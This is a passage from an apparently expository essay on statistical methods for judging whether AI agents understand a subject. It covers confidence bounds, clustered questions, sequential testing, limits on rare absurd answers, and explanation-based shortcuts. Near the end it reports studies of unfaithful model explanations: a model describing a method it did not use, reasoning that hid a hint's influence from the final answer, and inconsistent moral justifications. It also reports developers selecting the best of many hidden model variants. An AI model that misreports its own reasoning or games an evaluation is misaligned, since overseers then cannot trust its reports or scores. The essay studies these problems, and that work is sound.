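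The table gives the lower bound that each method produces for two results, with a nominal error of 5%:

| Method | 20 right out of 20 | 850 right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.000 | 0.831 |
| Wilson | 0.881 | 0.830 |
| Bayesian | 0.867 | 0.830 |
| Exact | 0.861 | 0.830 |
| Chernoff | 0.861 | 0.821 |

The choice of method hardly matters with 1,000 questions, but with 20 the normal approximation can give absurd results. If the agent answers every question correctly, the scores on individual questions don't vary, so the estimated interval has zero width and the agent would pass at any grade, even 0.999.

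Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure how often different methods' intervals contain the true average. They drew true averages evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 80,000 sets of answers, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, contained the true average only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, came close to their stated levels, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.

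This comparison favours the Bayesian method, which assumes the same even spread of true averages that generated the data. In further simulations with other spreads, it generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. More seriously for a pass/fail test, the simulations measure how often intervals are right on average over many agents, whereas the error allowance is supposed to hold for each agent. Suppose the passing grade is 0.88 and an agent with a true average of 0.879 answers 20 questions. It gets all 20 right 7.6% of the time, and Wilson's method then passes it, so its false-pass rate is above 5%. The exact and Chernoff methods would not pass it even with all 20 right.

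The exact method is therefore the natural choice for right/wrong scores. It keeps the guarantee and requires fewer right answers than the Chernoff bound. With 1,000 questions and a passing grade of 0.8, an agent needs 822 right answers instead of 831. If the examiner gives partial credit, the coin-toss methods no longer apply without changes, but the Chernoff bound still does.

### What related questions cost

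All these methods assume that the examiner drew the questions independently. Many tests instead take several questions from one source, such as a text passage or a template, and an agent that can answer one of them can often answer the rest. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, the set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempted each problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much the model's score varied from set to set:

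| Templates × versions of each | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

Each set has 100 problems, and the ordinary intervals are about 13 to 14 points wide in every row. With ten templates, these intervals fail to contain the true score about half the time.

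Survey statisticians have long described this loss by the design effect, the factor by which related questions inflate the variance of an average. If there are *m* questions from each source, and the scores on two questions from the same source have a correlation of ρ, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. With ten versions of each template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 100/7.66 = 13 independent ones. Writing more versions would hardly help, because ten templates can never be worth more than 10/0.74, or about 13.5, independent questions.

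The standard deviation in the table grows by a factor of 3.5, more than the square root of 7.66, which is about 2.8. This is because the sets drawn from 100 templates included a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. Qiu used a formula that accounts for this and predicted a factor of 3.49, close to the measured 3.52.

Suppose the 1,000 chemistry questions had been ten versions each of 100 templates, with the same correlation. They would count as about 130 independent questions, and the lower bound for an average of 0.85 would fall from 0.821 to about 0.76. The agent would no longer meet a passing grade of 0.8. The examiner can avoid estimating the correlation by using a stricter calculation, which averages the ten scores for each template and treats the result as a single score between 0 and 1. If the examiner drew the 100 templates independently,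 the Chernoff bound applies to these 100 scores and gives a lower bound of 0.75.

Templates do no harm if they make up the whole scope and the examiner draws one at random for each question, because the draws are then independent even when two questions share a template. The questions are no longer independent draws from the scope if the examiner chooses a few templates and takes many questions from each.

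Questions from the same source can be less alike than questions from the same template. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu estimated a correlation of only 0.037 between tasks from the same project. Scores on 40 tasks, twenty from each of two projects, varied about as much as scores on 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set. The effective sample size therefore fell by about a third, compared with nearly nine tenths for templates.

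A test with very few sources can't give a good estimate of the correlation, so Qiu recommends using earlier results on the same benchmark or a pilot with at least 15 sources. When each problem was scored by the share of attempts the model got right, widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their success rate on concentrated sets back to between 93% and 98%. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, and for small samples only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups reached its stated level. The correlation of 0.74 describes one small model, and a stronger model that solves almost every template may have quite a different correlation, so an examiner should check the figure before reusing it.

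### Testing many versions of a model

The error allowance applies to one test of one agent. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, none of which qualifies, and each has a 5% chance of a false pass. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer can then release that version and report only its result.

Developers have privately tested many versions of a model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that before one release, Meta tried 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that ranks models by users' preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice on the same kind of ranking and found that trying 20 variants of a model with an average rating of 1,200 raised the best variant's rating by about 50 points.

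The 64% is an upper limit when the versions resemble each other, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes and so get lucky together. In Yang and Chen's illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Their method assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants beforehand. No such correction covers a developer who adjusts each new version after seeing which test questions the last one missed, because that is training on the test.

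If the examiner knows that there are 20 versions, dividing δ by 20 keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below 5%, however the results are related. For an agent that averages 0.9 on 1,000 questions, this lowers the bound only from 0.875 to 0.864. The chemistry agent's bound falls from 0.821 to 0.808, which is still above 0.8. An agent that averages 0.85 needs 716 questions to pass at 0.8 instead of 358.

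Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer has tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a published result could survive. A wide margin above the passing grade protects against such attempts as well as against ordinary bad luck. The chemistry agent's average would still meet the passing grade, with a total error of at most 5%, if the agent were the best of up to 217 versions. An agent that averaged 0.831 would meet the passing grade only if no other version had been tested.

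### Looking at the results early

An examiner who checks the results after every few questions and stops as soon as the agent passes is also making repeated attempts. So is one who gets no conclusion after 1,000 questions, asks 1,000 more and applies the same bounds again. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's guarantee holds only if the examiner checks the results once, after a number of questions chosen in advance, though the third verdict, no conclusion, makes it tempting to continue.

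In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models on a leaderboard and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Intervals with a nominal error of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the runs, depending on the method.

The simplest repair is to plan the looks and divide the error allowance among them. With a look after every 100 questions, up to 1,000, the examiner can use δ/10 each time. An agent that steadily averages 0.9 then passes at a grade of 0.8 after 200 questions, and one that averages 0.85 passes after 700. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Pocock's method, a less wasteful version from clinical trials that allows for successive looks sharing most of their data. One of the paper's stopping rules ends the test once a model is clearly above or below a threshold, as a passing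 grade requires. A different rule, which accepts an uncertainty of 2.5 points either way, reduced the testing needed by 80% on results for 206 models that handle images and text.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets an examiner decide after each question whether to stop and give a verdict. Educational testers were applying it to computerised mastery tests by the early 1980s, and Bhardwaj applies it to AI agents. The examiner chooses two accuracy levels, say 0.9 for an agent that should pass and 0.8 for one that should fail, and starts a running total at zero. Each right answer subtracts ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118, and each wrong answer adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, so one mistake cancels about six right answers. If the examiner accepts a 5% chance of failing an agent at 0.9 and a 10% chance of passing one at 0.8, the agent passes when the total falls to −2.25 and fails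 when it rises to 2.89. The test can therefore end after 20 questions if the agent gets them all right, or after five if it gets them all wrong.

Bhardwaj's formulas give this test an average length of about 54 questions for an agent at either level, compared with about 101 for a test of fixed length. (The worked example in *AgentAssay* gives other figures, which do not match the formulas.) The disadvantage is that an agent between the two levels, such as one at 0.85, may pass or fail, with no guarantee of which.

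Newer methods avoid the gap and also allow any number of looks. They produce confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so the examiner can stop at any point and for any reason. Khosravi and Huo explain the idea through an imaginary gambler. For a passing grade of 0.8, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the agent's scores will average more than 0.8. After each answer, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

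1 + λ(score − 0.8)

where λ sets the size of the bet and can depend only on earlier answers. If the agent's true average is 0.8 or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler can't expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ to δ. With δ = 0.05, the agent meets the passing grade as soon as the gambler has 20 units.

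With right/wrong scores and λ = 0.3125, each right answer raises the wealth by 6.25% and each wrong answer lowers it by 25%. If 85% of the answers are right, the wealth reaches 20 after about 358 questions, the same number as for a single look with the Chernoff bound. This λ is the best choice for an agent at 0.85, but the examiner doesn't know the agent's accuracy in advance. A λ of 0.2 would take about 417 questions and a λ of 0.5 about 682. Khosravi and Huo hedge by averaging the wealth of several gamblers who stake different amounts.

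A second gambler can bet that the average is below 0.8. The agent fails when that gambler reaches 2/δ, or 40 units, which keeps this half of the fail rule within its allowance of δ/2. To get a full interval instead of a verdict, the examiner repeats the game for every possible average and keeps the values against which no gambler has yet reached the limit, as *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to track a single model's accuracy on a benchmark, so the tester can stop after any question.

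All of these methods still need the questions in random order. If a chemistry exam begins with its easiest topic, the gambler may have 20 units before the agent has seen a question on acids. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that the model must stay the same throughout the test, which an examiner can't assume when the developer can update it between batches of questions.

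## Ridiculous answers and how rarely they may occur

The chemistry agent's average of 0.85 meets a passing grade of 0.8, but two of its 1,000 answers were ridiculous. Answers this rare barely change an average. If an agent that never gave ridiculous answers starts giving them 1% of the time, its expected score falls by at most 0.01, but a pupil who asks it 100 questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

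Even a low blunder rate also adds up over a single long task. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models of the time failed at tedious but easy tasks, such as counting words in long paragraphs, and suggests that they made a mistake along the way. An agent that blunders on average once in 2,000 steps has about a 5% chance of at least one blunder in 100 steps and a 39% chance in 1,000.

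Leyton-Brown and Shoham decided against banning ridiculous answers altogether. No finite number of questions can distinguish an agent that never gives a ridiculous answer from one that does so once in a billion answers, so a tester could never pass an agent with high confidence. A ban would also be stricter than ordinary usage, since we say that people understand a subject despite occasional lapses.

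A limit of zero does make sense for a scope small enough to test completely. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. For multiplication, a horizon of 99 would mean that the model gets all 9,801 products of two whole numbers from 1 to 99 right. The definition assumes the model is set to always give the same answer to the same question. A model whose answers vary could get all 9,801 right in one test and miss one in the next.

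### Choosing the limit

Leyton-Brown and Shoham derive RID from a run of questions that an acceptable agent should usually get through without a ridiculous answer. If the agent's rate is *r* and the examiner draws the questions independently, the chance of *m* answers without a ridiculous one is (1 − *r*)^*m*. Asking for a 95% chance over 100 questions gives

(1 − RID)^100 = 0.95

RID = 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.000513

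This is about one answer in 1,950. (The paper prints 0.00052.) A run of 1,000 questions gives a limit ten times lower.

The choice of 100 questions and 95% is mathematically arbitrary. Requiring a 99% chance of no ridiculous answers over 100 questions would lower the limit to about 0.0001, while the paper's introduction suggests 0.001. It makes more sense to base the choice on how the agent will be used. At a rate of 0.0005, a tutor that answers 100 questions from a pupil in a term will probably give that pupil no ridiculous answers, but a pharmacy helpline that answers 1,000 questions a day will give one about every other day.

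### The rule of three

Suppose an agent answers *n* random questions without a single ridiculous answer. Its true rate could still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a record unlikely. The examiner can rule out any rate at which the chance of the record, (1 − *r*)^*n*, is below the error allowance of 0.05. The highest rate that remains is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 flawless answers, the rate of ridiculous answers could still be as high as 0.003, six times the limit.

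To bring the bound down to 0.000513, an agent needs 5,841 flawless answers. At the chemistry examiner's rounded limit of 0.0005, it needs 5,990. Each ridiculous answer makes the test much longer:

| Ridiculous answers | Questions needed to pass at a limit of 0.0005 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 |
| 1 | about 11,500 |
| 2 | about 15,400 |
| 3 | about 18,900 |

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb, ten times as many as for the average. Even then, an agent's true rate of ridiculous answers must be well below the limit for it to have a reasonable chance of passing. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of answering 5,990 questions without a ridiculous answer.

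Failing an agent takes far less evidence than passing one. An agent that steadily gives ridiculous answers to 1% of questions fails after about 180 questions. On a test of 19 questions or fewer, a single ridiculous answer is enough to fail, because an agent within the limit would hardly ever give one in so few questions.

### The verdict on the chemistry agent

The chemistry agent gave two ridiculous answers in 1,000, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.008. The limit of 0.0005 lies inside this range, so the overall verdict is "no conclusion", despite the agent's good average. The exact method gives a narrower range, 0.0002 to 0.006, and the same verdict.

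The examiner could not have passed any agent with a test of this length, because even with no ridiculous answers the bound would be 0.003. Failing the agent would have required four ridiculous answers.

The examiner's best option is to plan a longer test. If the agent keeps giving two ridiculous answers per 1,000, about 2,900 questions are enough to fail it. An examiner who doesn't want to fix the length in advance can use the imaginary gambler from the previous section, who now bets that ridiculous answers are rarer than 0.0005. With λ = 0.5, the gambler reaches 20 units after about 12,000 answers if none are ridiculous, and each ridiculous answer adds about 2,800 questions.

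### Why the choice of bound matters here

The Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds gave fairly similar results for the average score, but they differ enormously for rates close to zero. Hoeffding's bound has to cover the worst case, in which half the answers are ridiculous and the observed rate varies most from sample to sample. It therefore shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, however rare ridiculous answers are. The Chernoff bound accounts for the smaller variation at very low rates, so it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of questions itself when none of the answers are ridiculous.

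After 10,000 flawless answers, the Chernoff bound is 0.0003 and Hoeffding's is 0.012. Leyton-Brown and Shoham conclude that Hoeffding's bound would require over ten million flawless answers to reach their limit of 0.00052, but their formula omits a factor of 2, and the correct figure is about 5.5 million. They are still clearly right to choose the Chernoff bound, which requires fewer than 6,000.

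The same weakness affects a newer method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) has a model answer one question repeatedly until there is enough evidence that its rate of invalid answers is above or below a limit. The system gives the user an answer only if the rate is shown to be below the limit, and if there is never enough evidence either way, the question stays undecided. The evidence can be checked any number of times, but the method relies on a version of Hoeffding's bound. About 300 valid answers are enough for a limit of 10%, while for a limit of 0.05% the model would have to answer the same question about 14 million times.

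### Paying people to mark 10,000 answers

Having people mark 10,000 answers at $10 each costs $100,000. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call this prohibitive because the examiner has to repeat the marking whenever the developer retrains the model or the set of questions changes.

Marking by a language model is much cheaper, but its false alarms can decide the verdict. Suppose the marker wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable answers as ridiculous. An agent that never gives a ridiculous answer then appears to give 50 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit, and fails. Even on a test of 1,000 questions, it would fail nearly three quarters of the time. Asking more questions makes the problem worse, because the examiner becomes more certain of a rate produced entirely by the marker's errors.

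A marker that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 is still not accurate enough. On a 10,000-question test, a single flag prevents a pass under the Chernoff bound, and a flawless agent would get at least one flag 63% of the time.

Errors in the answer key can also cause false alarms. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that errors in the keys were common enough to hide how often models really failed. The corrected questions showed that leading models of the time still got some elementary word problems wrong.

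### Having people check only the flagged answers

The examiner can use a model to mark all 10,000 answers and pay people to check only the ones it flags. With 50 false alarms and a handful of real cases, the human marking costs about $500 instead of $100,000. People can usually confirm quickly that an answer is absurd, and a second person can check each flagged answer independently for another $500.

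This removes the false alarms but not the ridiculous answers that the model misses. If the model catches 80% of them, the true rate is 1.25 times the confirmed rate, so the examiner has to show that the confirmed rate is below 0.0004 instead of 0.0005. That takes about 7,500 answers without a confirmed case. If the model catches only half, it takes about 12,000 such answers.

An examiner can estimate how many ridiculous answers a marker catches by planting known ones among the real answers. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers works less well, because ridiculous answers are so rare that 1,000 unflagged answers would probably contain none. By the rule of three, a marker that catches all of 60 planted answers probably misses fewer than 5% of such answers. The planted answers need to resemble the agent's real blunders, because a marker that notices an absurd quantity, such as 18 tonnes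 of water, may overlook a fluent paragraph whose conclusion contradicts its opening.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Engineers estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records by extending the pattern of the highest floods so far. This method comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that researchers have begun to apply to language models. A forecaster first estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on each test question, even if it behaved well when asked. The forecaster then uses the highest of these estimates to predict the highest risk likely to occur among many new questions.

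*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 later queries would be, in a setting where users try to misuse the model. With the better of two methods, the average error on a logarithmic scale fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. If the logarithms are natural, an error of 1.3 means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about four. The other method assumed a different shape for the tail of the distribution, and its error stayed near 2.3 even with more queries.

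*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used more test data, with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries (7,725 in all). It used 30% of them to predict the risks in the other 70%. If a share F of queries has a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries is riskier than τ is 1 − F^*n*. With F = 0.999 and *n* = 1,000, this chance is 63%. The predictions were reliable at several levels of harm. But if paraphrases of the same query fell on both sides of the split, the test queries closely resembled those used for prediction, which made the test easier than forecasting the risks of a real user's questions.

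These methods forecast the worst question, whereas RID limits the average rate over the whole scope. An examiner can still use the individual risks, because their weighted average is the rate. If a model has a 10% chance of a ridiculous answer on three of 1,000 equally weighted questions and none on the others, its rate on that sample is 0.0003, even if it answered all three sensibly. Averaging the risks gives a better estimate than counting ridiculous answers, but the rule of three still applies. With fewer than about 6,000 questions, the examiner can't rule out a small group of untested questions that the model always answers ridiculously, except by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution. A forecast could help the examiner decide whether the full test is worth paying for.

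### Does the verdict of 2024 still stand?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham wrote in 2024 that language models "invariably fail" in larger or more demanding scopes. The question in their ChatGPT example was not chosen at random. If it had been, the example would have counted heavily, because a fail requires little evidence.

Absurd answers to simple questions remained easy to find. In February 2026, Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială* reported on a test in which 53 models had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. On the first attempt, 42 recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 were among the 11 that recommended driving.

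The best recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) that tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On average, these five models were consistently right on only 85.8% of the families, although they succeeded at least once in every family. Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with a gold-medal performance at the world finals of university programming, progress on the Navier–Stokes problem (about the equations of fluid flow), and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

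If every wrong answer counted as ridiculous, an error rate of 2% to 4% would be 40 to 80 times the limit. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. If other kinds of error make up only about a quarter of the top models' wrong answers, they still come to between 0.5% and 1% of all answers, at least ten times the limit.

But these error rates come from a search for weak spots, which would be far rarer in a random sample of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts and a failure would look "logically absurd". Suppose a model gives ridiculous answers to 3% of questions of this kind and to no others. It stays within the limit of 0.0005 if such questions make up less than a sixtieth of the scope. A chemistry scope without pictures might well meet that condition, but one that includes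 reading diagrams probably wouldn't.

Failures can also depend on details that a syllabus would not mention. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to count repeated items in a list. One leading model counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few isolated errors, but beyond that its accuracy collapsed almost immediately. Another could count up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Across 77 models that can run with or without extended reasoning, switching it on made no difference to the median result but used a median of 224 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

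The evidence doesn't support "invariably fail" as a general statement about models of late 2026. Their averages would now satisfy a passing grade of 0.8 in many subjects, and nobody has shown whether their rate of ridiculous answers in, say, school chemistry is above or below 0.0005. A perfect score on the 544 prompts of Humanity's First Exam would bound the rate only at 0.0055, and the bound would be higher after allowing for how closely the variants are related. AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions, is just long enough, but its marking doesn't separate ridiculous answers from ordinary mistakes.

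The full test is already practical for subjects like arithmetic, since a program can generate and mark 10,000 questions at almost no cost. For most other subjects, marking is the obstacle. New tests are also unlikely to settle whether an agent understands a subject if their makers keep searching for failures. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that models have made significant progress on the exam over six months, and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

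### Who decides what is ridiculous

With a limit this low, the verdict depends heavily on which mistakes the examiner counts as ridiculous. An agent that makes mistakes on 15% of questions stays within 0.0005 only if fewer than one mistake in 300 is ridiculous. Two reasonable examiners could easily disagree about more than one mistake in 300. If the agent gives the mass of a mole of water as 18 kilograms, one examiner may call the answer ridiculous, while another may consider it a slip with the units that a student could make.

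A written rule helps, for example that a mass is ridiculous if it is wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. If possible, it should be written before the examiner sees the answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow additions afterwards, partly because nobody can list every absurdity in advance and partly because a developer could train a model to avoid the listed ones. People who don't know which agent gave the answer could decide on additions.

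The framework treats all ridiculous answers alike, though Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that it could count every score below 0.01 as ridiculous. Mohandas lets more serious violations count for more, which would suit a subject like pharmacy, where a plausible but fatal dose may be a worse error than a laughable answer that harms no one. A correct answer can also rest on absurd reasoning. In the car wash test, Mediafax reports, two of the models that recommended driving did so on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. A scoring function based only on the answer would give them full marks.

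### Would people pass?

Nobody knows whether a chemistry teacher would meet a limit of 0.0005, because none has answered 6,000 questions to find out. On trick questions, people would miss the limit by a wide margin if every wrong answer counted as ridiculous. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a common-sense test about situations involving space, time or social cues, on which nine people set a human baseline of 84%. The best model listed on SimpleBench's own page in November 2025 scored 76.4%, and the website Tabbit now gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but their error rate of about 16% is more than 300 times the limit. Humanity's First Exam also uses tasks that a majority of people can do, which is a much weaker requirement than avoiding ridiculous mistakes in 99.95% of answers.

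People's wrong answers may be more forgivable, and an examiner can check by asking again. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 49 people everyday questions, later in the session repeated each one they had got wrong, and then asked them to justify their answer. Someone who corrects the answer the second time probably had a lapse or guessed, while someone who repeats and defends it has a misconception. The same procedure works for models. The difference doesn't matter under the definition, since either kind of answer scores 0 when the examiner first asks.

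An examiner could also base the limit on how often people give ridiculous answers. Since 6,000 questions are too many for one teacher, 100 teachers could answer 60 each. If they gave 12 ridiculous answers in total, their rate would be about 0.002. Under a limit of 0.0005, an agent could give ridiculous answers at most a quarter as often as a typical teacher. That may be a sensible standard for a tutor that talks to a million pupils, but it is hard to defend as a requirement for understanding chemistry.

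## Using explanations to ask fewer questions

An agent has to give about 6,000 answers, none of them ridiculous, before an examiner can pass it at a limit of 0.0005. Leyton-Brown and Shoham try to shorten the test by asking the agent to explain its answers, as school exams often do. If an agent says that 312 × 47 is 14,664 and explains this with a general multiplication program, the examiner can give the agent credit for every multiplication question in the scope.

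### Procedures and persuasive prose

An explanation can reduce the number of questions only if it is an exact procedure, such as a piece of code, an equation or a lookup in a specified table. For example, Leyton-Brown and Shoham would accept a reference to a company's employee database for the question of whether John works there. The examiner has to know which questions the procedure covers and what score its answers would get.

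Their ChatGPT session from 2023 contains explanations that don't qualify. Event B happened during event A, and event C started after A did and ended before B did. ChatGPT restated these facts neatly and inferred that C must have started after B because it ended before B. That doesn't follow, because if B runs from four o'clock to eight, C could run from two to six or from five to six. ChatGPT then gave the order as B, C, A, although its own list had A starting first. When the user reminded it that events have duration, it apologised and argued just as confidently for A, C, B.

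An examiner can't predict from either argument how ChatGPT would handle another question about three events. The examiner could predict this from a program that tried every possible order of the start and end times. For the original question, that program would report that the facts don't determine the order. Researchers make a related distinction between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a fluent and coherent explanation can still be unfaithful.

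### The modified test

Suppose the agent has supplied several procedures that cover separate parts of the scope. Procedure *i* covers a share pᵢ of the total weight, and its answers all score sᵢ. Let rᵢ be 1 if those answers are ridiculous and 0 if they aren't. The examiner draws *n* random questions from the uncovered part, which has a share p̄ of the weight, and observes an average score of s̄ and a rate of ridiculous answers of r̄. With L and U as the same lower and upper bounds as before, the rules are:

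- The agent understands the scope if Σpᵢsᵢ + p̄ · L(s̄, n, δ) ≥ PG and Σpᵢrᵢ + p̄ · U(r̄, n, δ) ≤ RID.
- The agent does not understand the scope if Σpᵢsᵢ + p̄ · U(s̄, n, δ/2) < PG or Σpᵢrᵢ + p̄ · L(r̄, n, δ/2) > RID.
- Otherwise there is no conclusion.

The paper misprints rᵢ as sᵢ in the last condition for failing. As printed, the condition would fail an agent for being right, because a perfect program covering half the scope would add 0.5 to a sum that must not exceed 0.0005.

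Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove that this test also gives a wrong verdict with probability at most δ. The covered part contributes a known amount, so chance can affect only the sample from the rest, and the earlier proof applies to that sample unchanged.

### What an explanation is worth

In their example, half the scope is multiplication and half is literature. The agent supplies a correct procedure for multiplication and gets 33% of the literature questions right. Without the procedure, the examiner would sample both halves and find an average score of about 0.67. Averages of 0.33 and 0.67 are equally uncertain for the same number of questions, but uncertainty about literature now affects only half of the expected score. Halving the uncertainty by sampling alone would take four times as many questions, so each literature question counts as four drawn from the whole scope. For very rare ridiculous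 answers, doubling the number of questions halves the bound, so each literature question counts as only about two.

The factor of four depends on the agent getting 33% of the literature questions right. If answers score 1 or 0 and the agent gets a share *a* of the literature questions right, each one counts as roughly (1 + *a*)/*a* questions from the whole scope. The agent in the example would fail at a passing grade of 0.7. To pass, an agent has to get at least 40% of the literature questions right, which makes the factor 3.5 or less. At 80%, the factor is 2.25.

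The table shows how many questions an agent needs to pass each part of the test, with a passing grade of 0.8 and an error allowance of 0.05:

| Condition | No explanation | Multiplication covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 0.90 over the whole scope | 82 | 33 |
| Average of 0.85 over the whole scope | 358 | 139 |
| Limit of 0.0005, no ridiculous answers | 5,990 | 2,995 |

In the chemistry scope, procedures could plausibly cover balancing equations and molar masses, which together have 60% of the weight. The examiner would then need about 2,400 flawless answers on acids and bases. In a literature-only scope, procedures would save few or no questions.

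The agent can also offer procedures during the test. The examiner then removes the questions each procedure covers and, under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule, discards any earlier answers to them. If the agent says early on that 312 × 47 is 9 and later supplies a correct program, the examiner has to discard the wrong answer. But such answers are good evidence that the agent doesn't always do what its program does, so an examiner would be wise to keep them.

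### Does the agent use the procedure it gives?

The guarantee assumes that the agent used the procedure it described and that it would apply that procedure reliably to every question covered. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives direct evidence against the first assumption. It traces the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

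A model may also change methods within one type of question. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula to how accuracy in addition falls as the numbers get longer. The formula matched the results of two models but not those of Gemini Pro, perhaps because that model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt forced Gemini Pro to work through the digits in a set way, its errors matched the formula too.

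Most other evidence comes from experiments with hints. Researchers add a line to a multiple-choice question saying, for example, that a Stanford professor favours option B, and look at the cases where the model switches to B. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases overall, and individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Judging the reasoning by a second method changed the top three models' figures by 8 to 10 percentage points.

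An examiner who sees only the final answer learns less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55% of such cases the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, and in another 12% it mentioned the hint in neither. An omission doesn't prove that the reasoning is false, though, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. These experiments also concern prose about multiple-choice answers, and such prose wouldn't count as a procedure in the modified test.

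The first assumption matters less to the examiner than whether the explanation predicts the agent's other answers. If Claude's two paths always produced the same sum as carrying the 1, crediting it with the schoolbook method would give the right score. *Self-CTRL* (2026) evaluates explanations by whether a person or a piece of code can use them to predict what the model does on related inputs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well 18 models' explanations do this. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

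(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation scores one third. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, whereas the modified test assumes 100%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A multiplication program leaves much less room for this kind of inconsistency, but only if something runs it.

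### Does the agent apply it every time?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 explained flawlessly how to compare decimals but said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Claude compared the same two numbers correctly when it used them as a teaching example. Zhang attributes the problem to the way language models are built and expects it to persist in larger ones. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning, and the examples don't establish how often such failures occur.

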